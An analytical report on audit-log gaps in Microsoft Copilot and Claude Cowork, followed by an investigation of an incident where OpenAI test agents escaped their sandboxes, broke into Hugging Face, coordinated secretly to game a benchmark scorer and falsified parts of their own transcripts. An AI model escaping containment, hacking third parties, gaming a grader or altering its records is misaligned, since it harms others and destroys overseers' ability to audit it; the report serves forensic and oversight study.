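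The AccessedResources field can be empty in a normal audit record. In a sample entry from Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, someone uses Copilot in Word with a document open. The field is empty, and the document appears under Contexts, which describes where the user was working. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024), the field was also empty for questions about meetings and recorded videos until Microsoft changed this in 2024.

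### Entries without the file

Korman is the chief technology officer of Pistachio, a security training company that was developing a feature that used the audit log. On 4 July 2025, he was asking Copilot about files to generate some log entries. He noticed by chance that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents when the log did not show that it had accessed the file.

The log recorded the access normally when Copilot's answer linked to its source, but might not when the answer gave the same information without a link. The user could influence this through the wording of the request. Korman reports that accesses also went unrecorded by chance, although he couldn't provide a screenshot because Copilot had cut short his chat history.

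Accounts differ on what remained in the log. Korman calls the log empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event that lacked the file's name. The last two descriptions are compatible and probably more exact. If they are right, an investigator could still see that an employee had used Copilot, but the entry would look like one for a question that needed no file.

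Copilot works with the signed-in user's permissions, so the fault did not let anyone read files they weren't already allowed to open. It mattered most for detecting misuse by insiders. Korman's example is an employee who collects company documents before leaving to start a competitor. The employee has permission to read them, so the employer depends on the log to notice.

### Logging at the point of access

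Microsoft has not publicly explained the cause. The pattern suggests that Copilot's software compiled the list of accessed files from the references attached to the finished answer, so an answer without references produced an empty list. Copilot might instead have taken the text from a search index in a way that the logging code didn't count as opening a file.

In either case the remedy is to write the log entry where the software fetches the data. For a SharePoint document, that is the file store, which can log the access before it releases anything and refuse the request if logging fails. The user's instructions about the answer and the model's choice of what to cite then can't affect the record, as they can when the log is compiled from an answer that the audited user helped to shape.

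This approach records more than some customers would like. If an assistant fetches ten files and uses one, the log will connect the employee with nine documents they never saw. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros relays a related concern from the law firm Redgrave that if the log shows Copilot consulted a file, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as potentially relevant. A second field could mark which files the answer drew on. Logging too much is still better for investigators than logging too little, because they can discount unimportant entries but can't recover missing ones.

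A second record might also have exposed the fault much earlier. If SharePoint had logged each read separately, naming Copilot as the reader and the employee as the person it acted for, anyone comparing those entries with the Copilot audit log would have found files missing from the Copilot log.

### From the first warning to the fix

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had raised the problem in August 2024 at the Black Hat security conference. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reported his claim that attackers could use Copilot to find and extract data without producing logs. Korman, who learned of this only after making his own report, writes that Bargury had found and disclosed the same fault. Schwartz's article is too general to confirm that the two faults were identical, but Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's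 red team, the staff who test its products by attacking them, knew about his presentations.

Korman reported his finding to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July the company marked the report as "reproducing", the stage before work on a fix begins. When he returned on 10 July to collect more evidence, Copilot's behaviour had already changed. He asked what was happening, and Microsoft moved the report to the next stage without explanation. On 2 August it told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after.

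Korman's article appeared on 19 August. Within days, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros repeated the kind of request that had produced incomplete audit entries and found that the entry now listed the files Copilot had consulted. This was a single test, but neither Microsoft nor Korman ran it.

### No CVE and no notice

Korman had also asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it gives CVEs to fixes that customers must act on, and this one would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that this was not the company's policy. Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to do anything.

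Microsoft then told him that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", so the promise did not apply. It had not mentioned a rating to him before. In a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers either.

Korman accepts that the refusal fits Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quotes in its 2024 post, recommend a CVE if a flaw could cause significant harm or requires "action or risk assessment" by someone other than the supplier. Every customer that relied on its audit log had a risk to assess. Korman argues that Microsoft should apply these criteria to each flaw instead of relying on the severity rating.

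He is right about the customers, but Microsoft has reasons for a threshold. Notices about faults it has already fixed could distract customers from notices that require them to install something. According to the 2024 post, customers can avoid this by filtering out CVEs that need no action.

Microsoft could have told customers without issuing a CVE, as it did when it lost more than two weeks of security log data in September 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that Microsoft notified affected customers privately, and that a review, later made public, gave the cause and the hour the loss began. Microsoft may not have reached them all. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the company as saying it had contacted all affected customers, but also reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had heard nothing.

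Microsoft has been more open about some later Copilot faults. In early 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes the company's advisory about the fault. SearchLeak, a data-theft flaw that OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes as critical, did receive a CVE.

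### Why a silent gap is worse than a known one

Korman mentions companies subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which may rely on Microsoft's log to meet some of the law's requirements. Suppose staff at a clinic gossip about a patient's diagnosis, and the privacy officer has to find out who read the patient's file. The log shows only a doctor and a nurse, both of whom were treating the patient. If the officer believes the log is complete, she will report that nobody else opened the file. But if a receptionist read it through Copilot during the faulty period, the officer will have given the patient and the regulator a false answer, and suspicion will fall on the doctor and the nurse.

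If Microsoft had told the clinic about the gap, she would have known that Copilot could have accessed a file without leaving a log entry. The log probably still showed which employees had used Copilot that week, and she could have searched their mailboxes for the patient's name, since those should have contained the text of their prompts and answers. So customers could do something about the gap, even though the fix was installed automatically.

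They had limited time to do it. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that audit data is kept for up to 180 days, or 365 with Microsoft's more expensive E5 licence. At 180 days, a clinic that read Korman's article on the day it appeared would already have lost its entries from before about 20 February 2025. If the fault dated back to Bargury's talk, the clinic could no longer have checked about half of the affected period.

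Other regulated employers have similar problems. *Control 3.1*, guidance on Copilot for financial firms, warns of material gaps in their regulatory record-keeping if they don't log Copilot interactions systematically. A firm could switch on everything the guidance recommends and still have an incomplete record without knowing it.

Employers can plan around gaps they know about. Microsoft says in a guide to Copilot auditing that the log doesn't cover Copilot interactions in Teams when transcripts are off. An employer that needs those records can require transcripts or forbid Copilot in certain meetings.

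The argument for requiring providers to disclose gaps in their logs is that customers can't confirm on their own that no records are missing, while the provider can inspect the code and its history. Korman could tell customers that a gap existed, but he couldn't know when it began or how many entries were incomplete. A useful notice would give the start and end of the gap, the kinds of entries affected, and any other records that might fill it.

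### Logging faults and changes since August 2025

Another gap came to light 12 days after the fix, when Datadog, which sells monitoring software, was testing Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours, and compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain. The log lacked four kinds of event: changes to an agent's authentication, changes to its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

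Together these omissions could have hidden a serious leak. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log, and the audit log would have recorded neither change. It also would not have recorded the anonymous conversations, because Microsoft creates CopilotInteraction entries only for signed-in users.

Microsoft again rated the problem "important", and by October it had fixed all four events. In November Datadog found that two of them were missing again, so a customer that had tested its log in October could no longer rely on the result. The researchers sent more test data over the winter, and one event began to appear some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its findings eight days later, the two events were still unreliable.

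Microsoft has extended what it logs. Microsoft (2025) announced that from late October it would record administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as deploying or updating one, though Topedia noted in February 2026 that this covered only agents made in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's description of CopilotInteraction entries now includes fields for whether an attempt to access an item succeeded, whether a policy blocked it, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the item. An earlier published version of the format had none of these fields.

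The largest extension covers Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents across a company. By June 2026, Microsoft was telling customers to audit each of these agents as they would a user, and it listed tool calls and exchanges between agents among the interactions covered. For its legal search and retention features, Microsoft lists only exchanges between agents and people. An investigator may therefore find an entry for a tool call but be unable to retrieve its content through those features.

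Finding the right records also takes work, because the evidence of an incident involving Copilot is spread across three Microsoft products. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) summarises guidance that Microsoft published in June to help security teams reconstruct these incidents. Redmond's *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft was separating the retention rules for Copilot interactions from those for Teams and extending the Copilot rules to Copilot's memory. Redmond's *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (2026) describes two audit events that record who opens the compliance tools.

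Korman and Datadog both found gaps by doing something and then checking whether the log recorded it, and customers can do the same. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, recommends sending Copilot a harmless test prompt and following it through the records. He uses this to find out why prompt text is missing, but it would also work for file names if the prompt asked about a known document. Datadog's experience suggests repeating the test regularly. The fault Korman found appeared with some answers and not others, which suggests also varying the form of the request.

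## Claude Cowork: an agent released before its audit coverage

Anthropic told business customers in writing that its audit records did not include Claude Cowork's actions, whereas Microsoft kept quiet about the gap in Copilot's log.

Cowork is an agent for office work that began as part of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers. It can read files, run code in a sandbox (an area closed off from the rest of the machine), search the web, and use services such as Slack and Google Calendar through connectors, according to Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*. Anthropic's April 2026 post *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says that most use of Cowork in companies is outside engineering, in departments such as operations, finance and legal. People in those departments are probably less likely than programmers to look for a session log on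 their disk.

### No audit record in spring 2026

In late March 2026, Cowork was still a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, in the data exports that an organisation's owner can request, or in the Compliance API, which a customer's security software uses to fetch records of how staff use Claude. Cowork stored its conversation history on each user's computer, and administrators could not manage or export it. To review what Cowork had done for an employee, an employer would have needed access to that employee's computer.

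Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails for compliance, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". This was awkward to follow because Cowork was on by default and its only switch covered the whole organisation. A bank that wanted it for marketing but not for the trading desk had to contact Anthropic. In April, Anthropic let Enterprise administrators turn Cowork on for chosen groups and, in the same announcement, made it generally available on all paid plans. The Compliance API did not cover Cowork until August.

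The warning was still useful, and customers of other agents often have less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, reports that 135 of its 240 safety-related fields have no public information. That total covers safety information in general, so it doesn't show how many of the 30 products give users or administrators a trace of the agent's actions.

### Telemetry in the meantime

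Until August, companies could fall back on telemetry. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts could have Cowork send events in the open-standard OpenTelemetry format to a collector, a program that receives them for the customer. From there the events can go into the security tools that hold the company's other logs.

Niemi lists five types of event: a user's prompt, a request to the model, an error in such a request, a decision about whether a tool may run, and the result of a tool call. Newer versions also send an event when the model produces text. Each event carries the user's email address, a session identifier, and a prompt.id. All events that follow from one prompt share the same prompt.id, so an investigator can filter by it to find them together. The prompt.id links only Cowork's own events, not the entries in the calendar service's log.

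The decision events are the most useful for finding out who or what authorized an action. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, as it stood in June 2026, describes each event as recording the outcome and its source, which can be a user's temporary or permanent approval, a user's refusal, a setting, or a hook (a script that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work). An investigator can therefore distinguish an email that someone approved at the time from one sent under a standing permission.

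Cowork also has Claude Code's auto mode, which has made these events harder to interpret. Anthropic says that when the mode's classifier decides whether to allow a tool call, the event lists the source as "config". Only a separate field, which records the classifier's verdict, shows that software judged that particular call. Versions of Claude Desktop before 3.1623.0 don't send that field.

Anthropic said in March that the telemetry "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes", and still says so. It doesn't give its reasons, but how the export works suggests several. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator enters the collector's address, and a session already running keeps its old settings. The user's own device normally sends the events. In June Anthropic warned that if a company's network restrictions didn't allow the collector's address, the events would be lost without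 notice.

A customer may also struggle to notice that events are missing. Cowork numbers the events in a session, so a jump from 14 to 17 should suggest that two are missing. But Anthropic says the count starts over when a session stops and resumes, for example after Claude Desktop restarts. If the last few events before a restart were lost, there would be no gap in the numbers.

Some customers run Claude Desktop on models hosted by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If they block telemetry to Anthropic, Anthropic recommends using the export to keep an audit trail, but warns that it "isn't a complete record of a session". The collector receives no event for some messages people type. If the collector is unreachable, the app drops the events and shows no error. These customers probably have no better central record, since the transcripts Anthropic introduced in August don't cover them.

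### Session transcripts from August

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced the extended coverage as a beta for Enterprise customers. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a vendor's blog post, dates the change to 11 August. Each session record includes prompts, responses and the content of tool calls, along with the user's verified identity, session and message identifiers, and times. The beta left out Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions run on the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

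The runtime sends the conversation to the model in a new request after every tool result, so Anthropic's servers already receive most of what an auditor would want. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company stores these requests as they arrive and reconstructs the transcript from them, with nothing installed on the user's machine. The employer no longer needs the laptop to get the transcript, and wiping the laptop's history doesn't remove Anthropic's copy.

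The transcripts cover what the user asked and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Cowork runs a script that deletes a folder and prints nothing, the transcript will contain the command that started the script and an empty result, but no list of the deleted files. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a partial remedy, still in beta, that lets administrators run their own security sensor inside the virtual machine where Cowork executes code.

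Anthropic's transcripts also omit the model's reasoning, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tool definitions, images and PDFs. They include web search queries but have a placeholder instead of the results. These omissions matter most after a prompt injection. If someone had hidden instructions in an image, the transcript would show the resulting tool call and a note that an image had been there. An investigator would need to find the original image to explain the call.

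The user's machine sends the earlier conversation with each request, so it could in principle send a false version. To help investigators judge the transcript, Anthropic uses one field to mark any assistant message that it can't match to a response its servers captured. It warns that it has not verified who wrote those messages.

Hyrax objects that activity records cannot show whether anyone properly authorized the agent's access. For example, a transcript can show that Cowork opened a payroll file through a connector, but only the company's own records could show whether the employee should have had that connector.

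### Changes since the beta

By October, Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* described the session records as stable for Cowork and Claude Code, and Anthropic had added newer products, such as its Chrome extension, in beta. The records still didn't include Claude Code sessions in the cloud or on outside platforms, and they also excluded sessions under a zero data retention agreement.

Anthropic's current guide no longer includes the warning about regulated workloads. Healthcare organisations can now use Cowork on their own computers under the kind of agreement HIPAA requires, once they apply a particular configuration. Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years by default, but for only 30 days in organisations that have turned on its HIPAA settings. Those organisations have to export their transcripts every month if they want to be able to investigate anything older.

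Sessions that run on Anthropic's servers have no default retention period, and Anthropic can't recover a session that a user deletes. An employee could therefore hide a task more easily by running it in Anthropic's cloud than on their own laptop, unless the employer had already exported the transcript.

The August change also didn't cover earlier sessions. Anthropic's *Visibility* says the company captures transcripts from members' machines only while the Compliance API is on, so a session from April, if it survives, is still on a member's computer. Anthropic's list of events for the separate audit log, which owners can download, includes sign-ins, file uploads and new conversations, but still no tool calls.

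### The meeting with capture on and off

The default for content capture, the setting that makes telemetry include text as well as metadata, has changed since Cowork's early months. Niemi wrote that Cowork sent full details automatically, but by June the documented default was metadata only. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, some older versions of Claude Desktop still send content if the administrator hasn't set a policy. A company running a mix of versions could therefore receive the text of one employee's prompts but only the length of another's.

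Administrators change the setting on each device through device-management software. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* lists five categories that administrators can turn on: users' prompts, the model's responses, tool inputs, tool outputs, and the complete requests and responses exchanged with the model. Turning on prompts normally turns on responses too. An empty list restricts the export to metadata, but this still includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders. A folder name such as "Redundancies" may reveal information the employer didn't intend to share.

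Suppose an employee asks Cowork on their own computer to move Thursday's meeting to Friday at two and tell the client. The table compares what an investigator could later find in the telemetry and, on an Enterprise plan, in the session transcript.

| Question | Telemetry, capture off | Telemetry, prompts and tool inputs on | Session transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Only the prompt's length | Full text | Full text |
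| Which tools ran? | Three calls, perhaps without the connectors' names | Calendar search, calendar change, email | Calendar search, calendar change, email |
| Which meeting moved, and who got the email? | No answer | Tool inputs, with long text cut short | Tool inputs, up to 10,000 bytes each by default |
| What did the calendar search find? | Size of the result | Size of the result | Text of the result |
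| Who or what allowed the email? | A user, a setting, a hook or the classifier | A user, a setting, a hook or the classifier | No answer |

Runlayer's *Claude Cowork monitoring* reports that when capture is off, prompts and tool inputs arrive as the word "REDACTED". An investigator can see who typed a short prompt and when, and that four requests to the model and three successful tool calls followed. Many tasks would leave the same pattern, including looking up a confidential document and emailing it to a competitor. The investigator can still use the times to search the mail server's log for a message sent at that moment.

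With capture on, the telemetry would contain the recipient's address and the meeting's new time. In June Anthropic truncated individual pieces of tool input at 512 characters, so a long email would be cut off. The telemetry might still not show why Cowork chose those recipients, since that depends on what the calendar search returned. Anthropic's documentation for outside clouds has a category for tool outputs, but its comparison of the two kinds of record lists only Claude Code as capturing them. The transcript does contain the search result if it is text, so it would include any instruction in the event's description to copy in the sales team.

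The transcript has no field for approvals. An Enterprise investigator has to combine the two records to learn what the email contained and whether the employee approved it. Anthropic says the records share identifiers for the organisation and the user. If the employee ran several sessions that morning, the investigator may have to match the records by time.

According to Anthropic, the telemetry never includes content from Cowork sessions started on the web or in the mobile app, scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, or chats that Claude moves into the cloud, whatever setting the administrator chooses. If the employee had sent the same request from a phone, the telemetry would have matched the "capture off" column.

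### Who can read the record

Enterprise administrators have the most evidence, since they can get both telemetry and transcripts, but they can still miss things. Anthropic's records list a scheduled cloud task as belonging to an agent, not a person, and its *List remote sessions* warns that a search by user leaves such sessions out. If an employee set up a task that emails a client every Monday, an investigator who searched for that employee's sessions wouldn't find the emails. The full list does identify the person who started each run, when Anthropic has recorded one, but it doesn't include the task's name or schedule.

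Team administrators get the telemetry but no transcripts, because the Compliance API is available only to Enterprise plans and customers of the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. This matters more now that Cowork also runs in the cloud, where Anthropic says sessions are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans. If someone on a Team plan runs the meeting errand from a phone, their administrator receives metadata and has no transcript to check it against. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* says that an account's Primary Owner can request members' data through an export. But in March those exports didn't include Cowork data, and Anthropic's current guide doesn't list them among the ways to monitor Cowork.

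Individual subscribers can't use the telemetry export or the Compliance API. They have the conversation, which Cowork stores on their computer or, for a cloud session, in their Claude account. That is probably enough for most tasks, since nobody else needs to check the work. But it is weak evidence in a dispute about a local session, because the subscriber's only record is a file they could have edited.

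An employee who uses Cowork at work sees the same view of the conversation as an individual subscriber, while the employer gets the fuller records. Only owners can create the keys that give access to the transcripts, and the telemetry goes to the company's collector. If the email about the meeting reached the wrong people and the employee said they never approved it, the event that could settle the dispute would be in the employer's log, and the employee would have to ask for it.

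## The Hugging Face intrusion: reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test of how well two models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The test, ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes that were supposed to be cut off from the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping on 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion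 on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own test was probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Investigators had records in three places. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts and the contents of Artifactory, and Hugging Face held its own platform logs. The third set was on an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Someone with no part in the test had rented it from a cloud company. Unlike the customers in the Copilot and ShadowLeak cases, these investigators had far more material than anyone could read.

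### Rebuilding the attack from outside

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the timeline that Hugging Face built from them. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face worked out which commands and test submissions the log entries represented, then matched them with its own platform logs.

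Matching entries between the sandbox log and the platform log is the best part of the method. A sandbox entry shows that an agent sent a command, and a platform entry shows that something arrived. If the two agree, the investigator doesn't have to rely on either log alone.

Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split up and encrypted what they sent. Hugging Face used language models to decipher most of it and to separate real damage from decoys. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days.

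People working without such help would probably need longer than "days". At one action a minute, one person would need about 293 hours to read 17,600 actions, which is more than seven 40-hour weeks. The agents carried them out in about 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds on average. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions fell on 11 July alone, and these would take 128 hours to read. Reading a whole cluster each minute would reduce the total to 105 hours, still about as long as the attack, and an encrypted command would take much longer than a minute.

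A model doing the reading can misread, and the platform logs also help to catch such errors. If GLM-5.2 had invented a command or badly misunderstood one, its account would probably not match a real event on Hugging Face's servers.

### What Hugging Face couldn't recover

The summary counts only the actions that the company could recover. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and deciphered most of the encrypted material. If an agent acted without going through that sandbox, Hugging Face could find a record of the action only in its own logs, if it could find one at all.

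The company also couldn't tell whose agents they were. In its 16 July announcement, it said it did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether the attacker had used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

Hugging Face probably also saw only a small part of the agents' work. The summary refers to "the agent", although investigators at OpenAI later counted about 700 that took part. The 17,600 actions average about 25 per agent, which is very few for programs that ran for hours or days. The agents did most of their planning on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, on OpenAI's network, so Hugging Face could see the commands that arrived but not the discussion that led to them.

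### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI had been receiving warnings for weeks. By its own account, agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory in mid-May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this early message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and correctly identified Artifactory as both a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

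A week later the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it and a permanent, unauthorised user account. OpenAI took the system down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new message board running.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance at the time, but responders had already identified the board on 27 June. More logging would have helped little if that finding never reached someone with the authority and context to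 act on it.

Reconstructing what the agents did was probably harder because many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for Artifactory. An access log that records only the account would have shown one user making all the requests, whether they came from one agent fetching a package or from hundreds of agents organising themselves.

There was also a delay at Hugging Face. Its monitoring caught the intrusion by correlating several signals in its security data, but by then the agents had spread through its internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which presumably wasn't the case before.

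The two companies linked their accounts of the attack almost by accident, through credentials that were the only thing their records had in common. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, still unaware that its own agents had carried it out. Four days later, it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating Artifactory. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

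### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders read its own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at the company's offices, over three visits in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was under contract to METR.

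By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

The first set of transcripts was much smaller, with about 285 that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agents behind only three. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and believed they had found the source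 of six more.

Anyone with two overlapping records can use this test. The board and the transcripts came from different systems, so a gap in one could be found by comparing it with the other.

The investigators estimate that even the fuller set covers only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest is missing because the agents' containers (the closed environments they ran in) sometimes reset and lost recent history. Other transcripts broke off early. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why.

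The transcripts also lacked the time of each action. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to restore the times, so the investigators estimated them. Whenever an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, they used that as a fixed point and spaced the steps in between evenly. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls as a check. The estimates were good in most cases, but the method is inaccurate when a single step takes unusually long.

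### Using a model to read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They had it search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading security checks, and then spot-checked its findings. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

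The analysis agents made some mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding title, without making clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

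GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they say they can't rule it out. A model from another company would have been a better choice in this respect, although Hugging Face's experience suggests that its safety filters might have blocked the work. OpenAI had to switch off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters before the investigators could use it properly.

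### Who set the terms

OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided much of what the investigation could cover. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, all about the agents, their instructions and the test. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

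OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so readers have to rely on paraphrases of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone as well as its facts.

Sceptics have many reasons for doubt here, and a footnote adds another. In it, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

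They reply that they still stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from the credits. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI gave them more data when they said the first sets were incomplete, and they regard the arrangement as a good precedent.

The reply is convincing about the agents' behaviour, because the tracing test would probably have exposed a badly selective set of transcripts, as it did the first time. It doesn't help answer the questions that OpenAI left out, such as whether the company should have stopped the tests in June. The public has only OpenAI's own account on that question.

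### Two readings of the motive

Hugging Face and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the test but disagree about what the agents were looking for.

In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face infers from the agents' actions that they wanted to "steal the test solutions". This was a sensible inference, because the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test.

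From the reasoning text, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting an answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

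The investigators had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, and 89 as also interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown which motive an agent had, because either one would have led it to download the same datasets.

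The reasoning text is also evidence of whether the agents knew they were out of bounds. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that they might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's view better than Fortune's suggestion. In a sample of them, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was not allowed. One noted that it had permission to attack only the test's target server and not Hugging Face.

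In another case, an agent asked on the message board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first dropped the idea. A log of actions at Hugging Face would not show this exchange, because the agent never sent the email.

What OpenAI should fix depends on the agents' motive. If they had mainly wanted the solutions, storing those more securely would be an obvious remedy, but if they mainly wanted to get past a scorer, it makes more sense to examine the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

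A model's reasoning text isn't a reliable guide to why it acts. There is some reason to take it seriously here, because the investigators searched for agents disguising their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. They did find agents interested in disguising their actions.

### A record that the agents could change

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The changes the team found were small and obvious, and where the agents stated a purpose in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The team could have missed subtler changes. It learned of the falsification only on its third visit, so a report based on the two days originally planned would have missed it.

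If an agent can change its own transcript, the investigator needs a second record that the agent can't reach. A hash chain would not be enough, because it can reveal later edits but not entries that were false when they were written.

Hugging Face's platform logs come closer to what is needed, because another company's software wrote them. An agent that altered its own transcript at OpenAI would not have changed the entry at Hugging Face. But the agents also gained full control of at least one Hugging Face production machine, so they could have altered any log stored only there.

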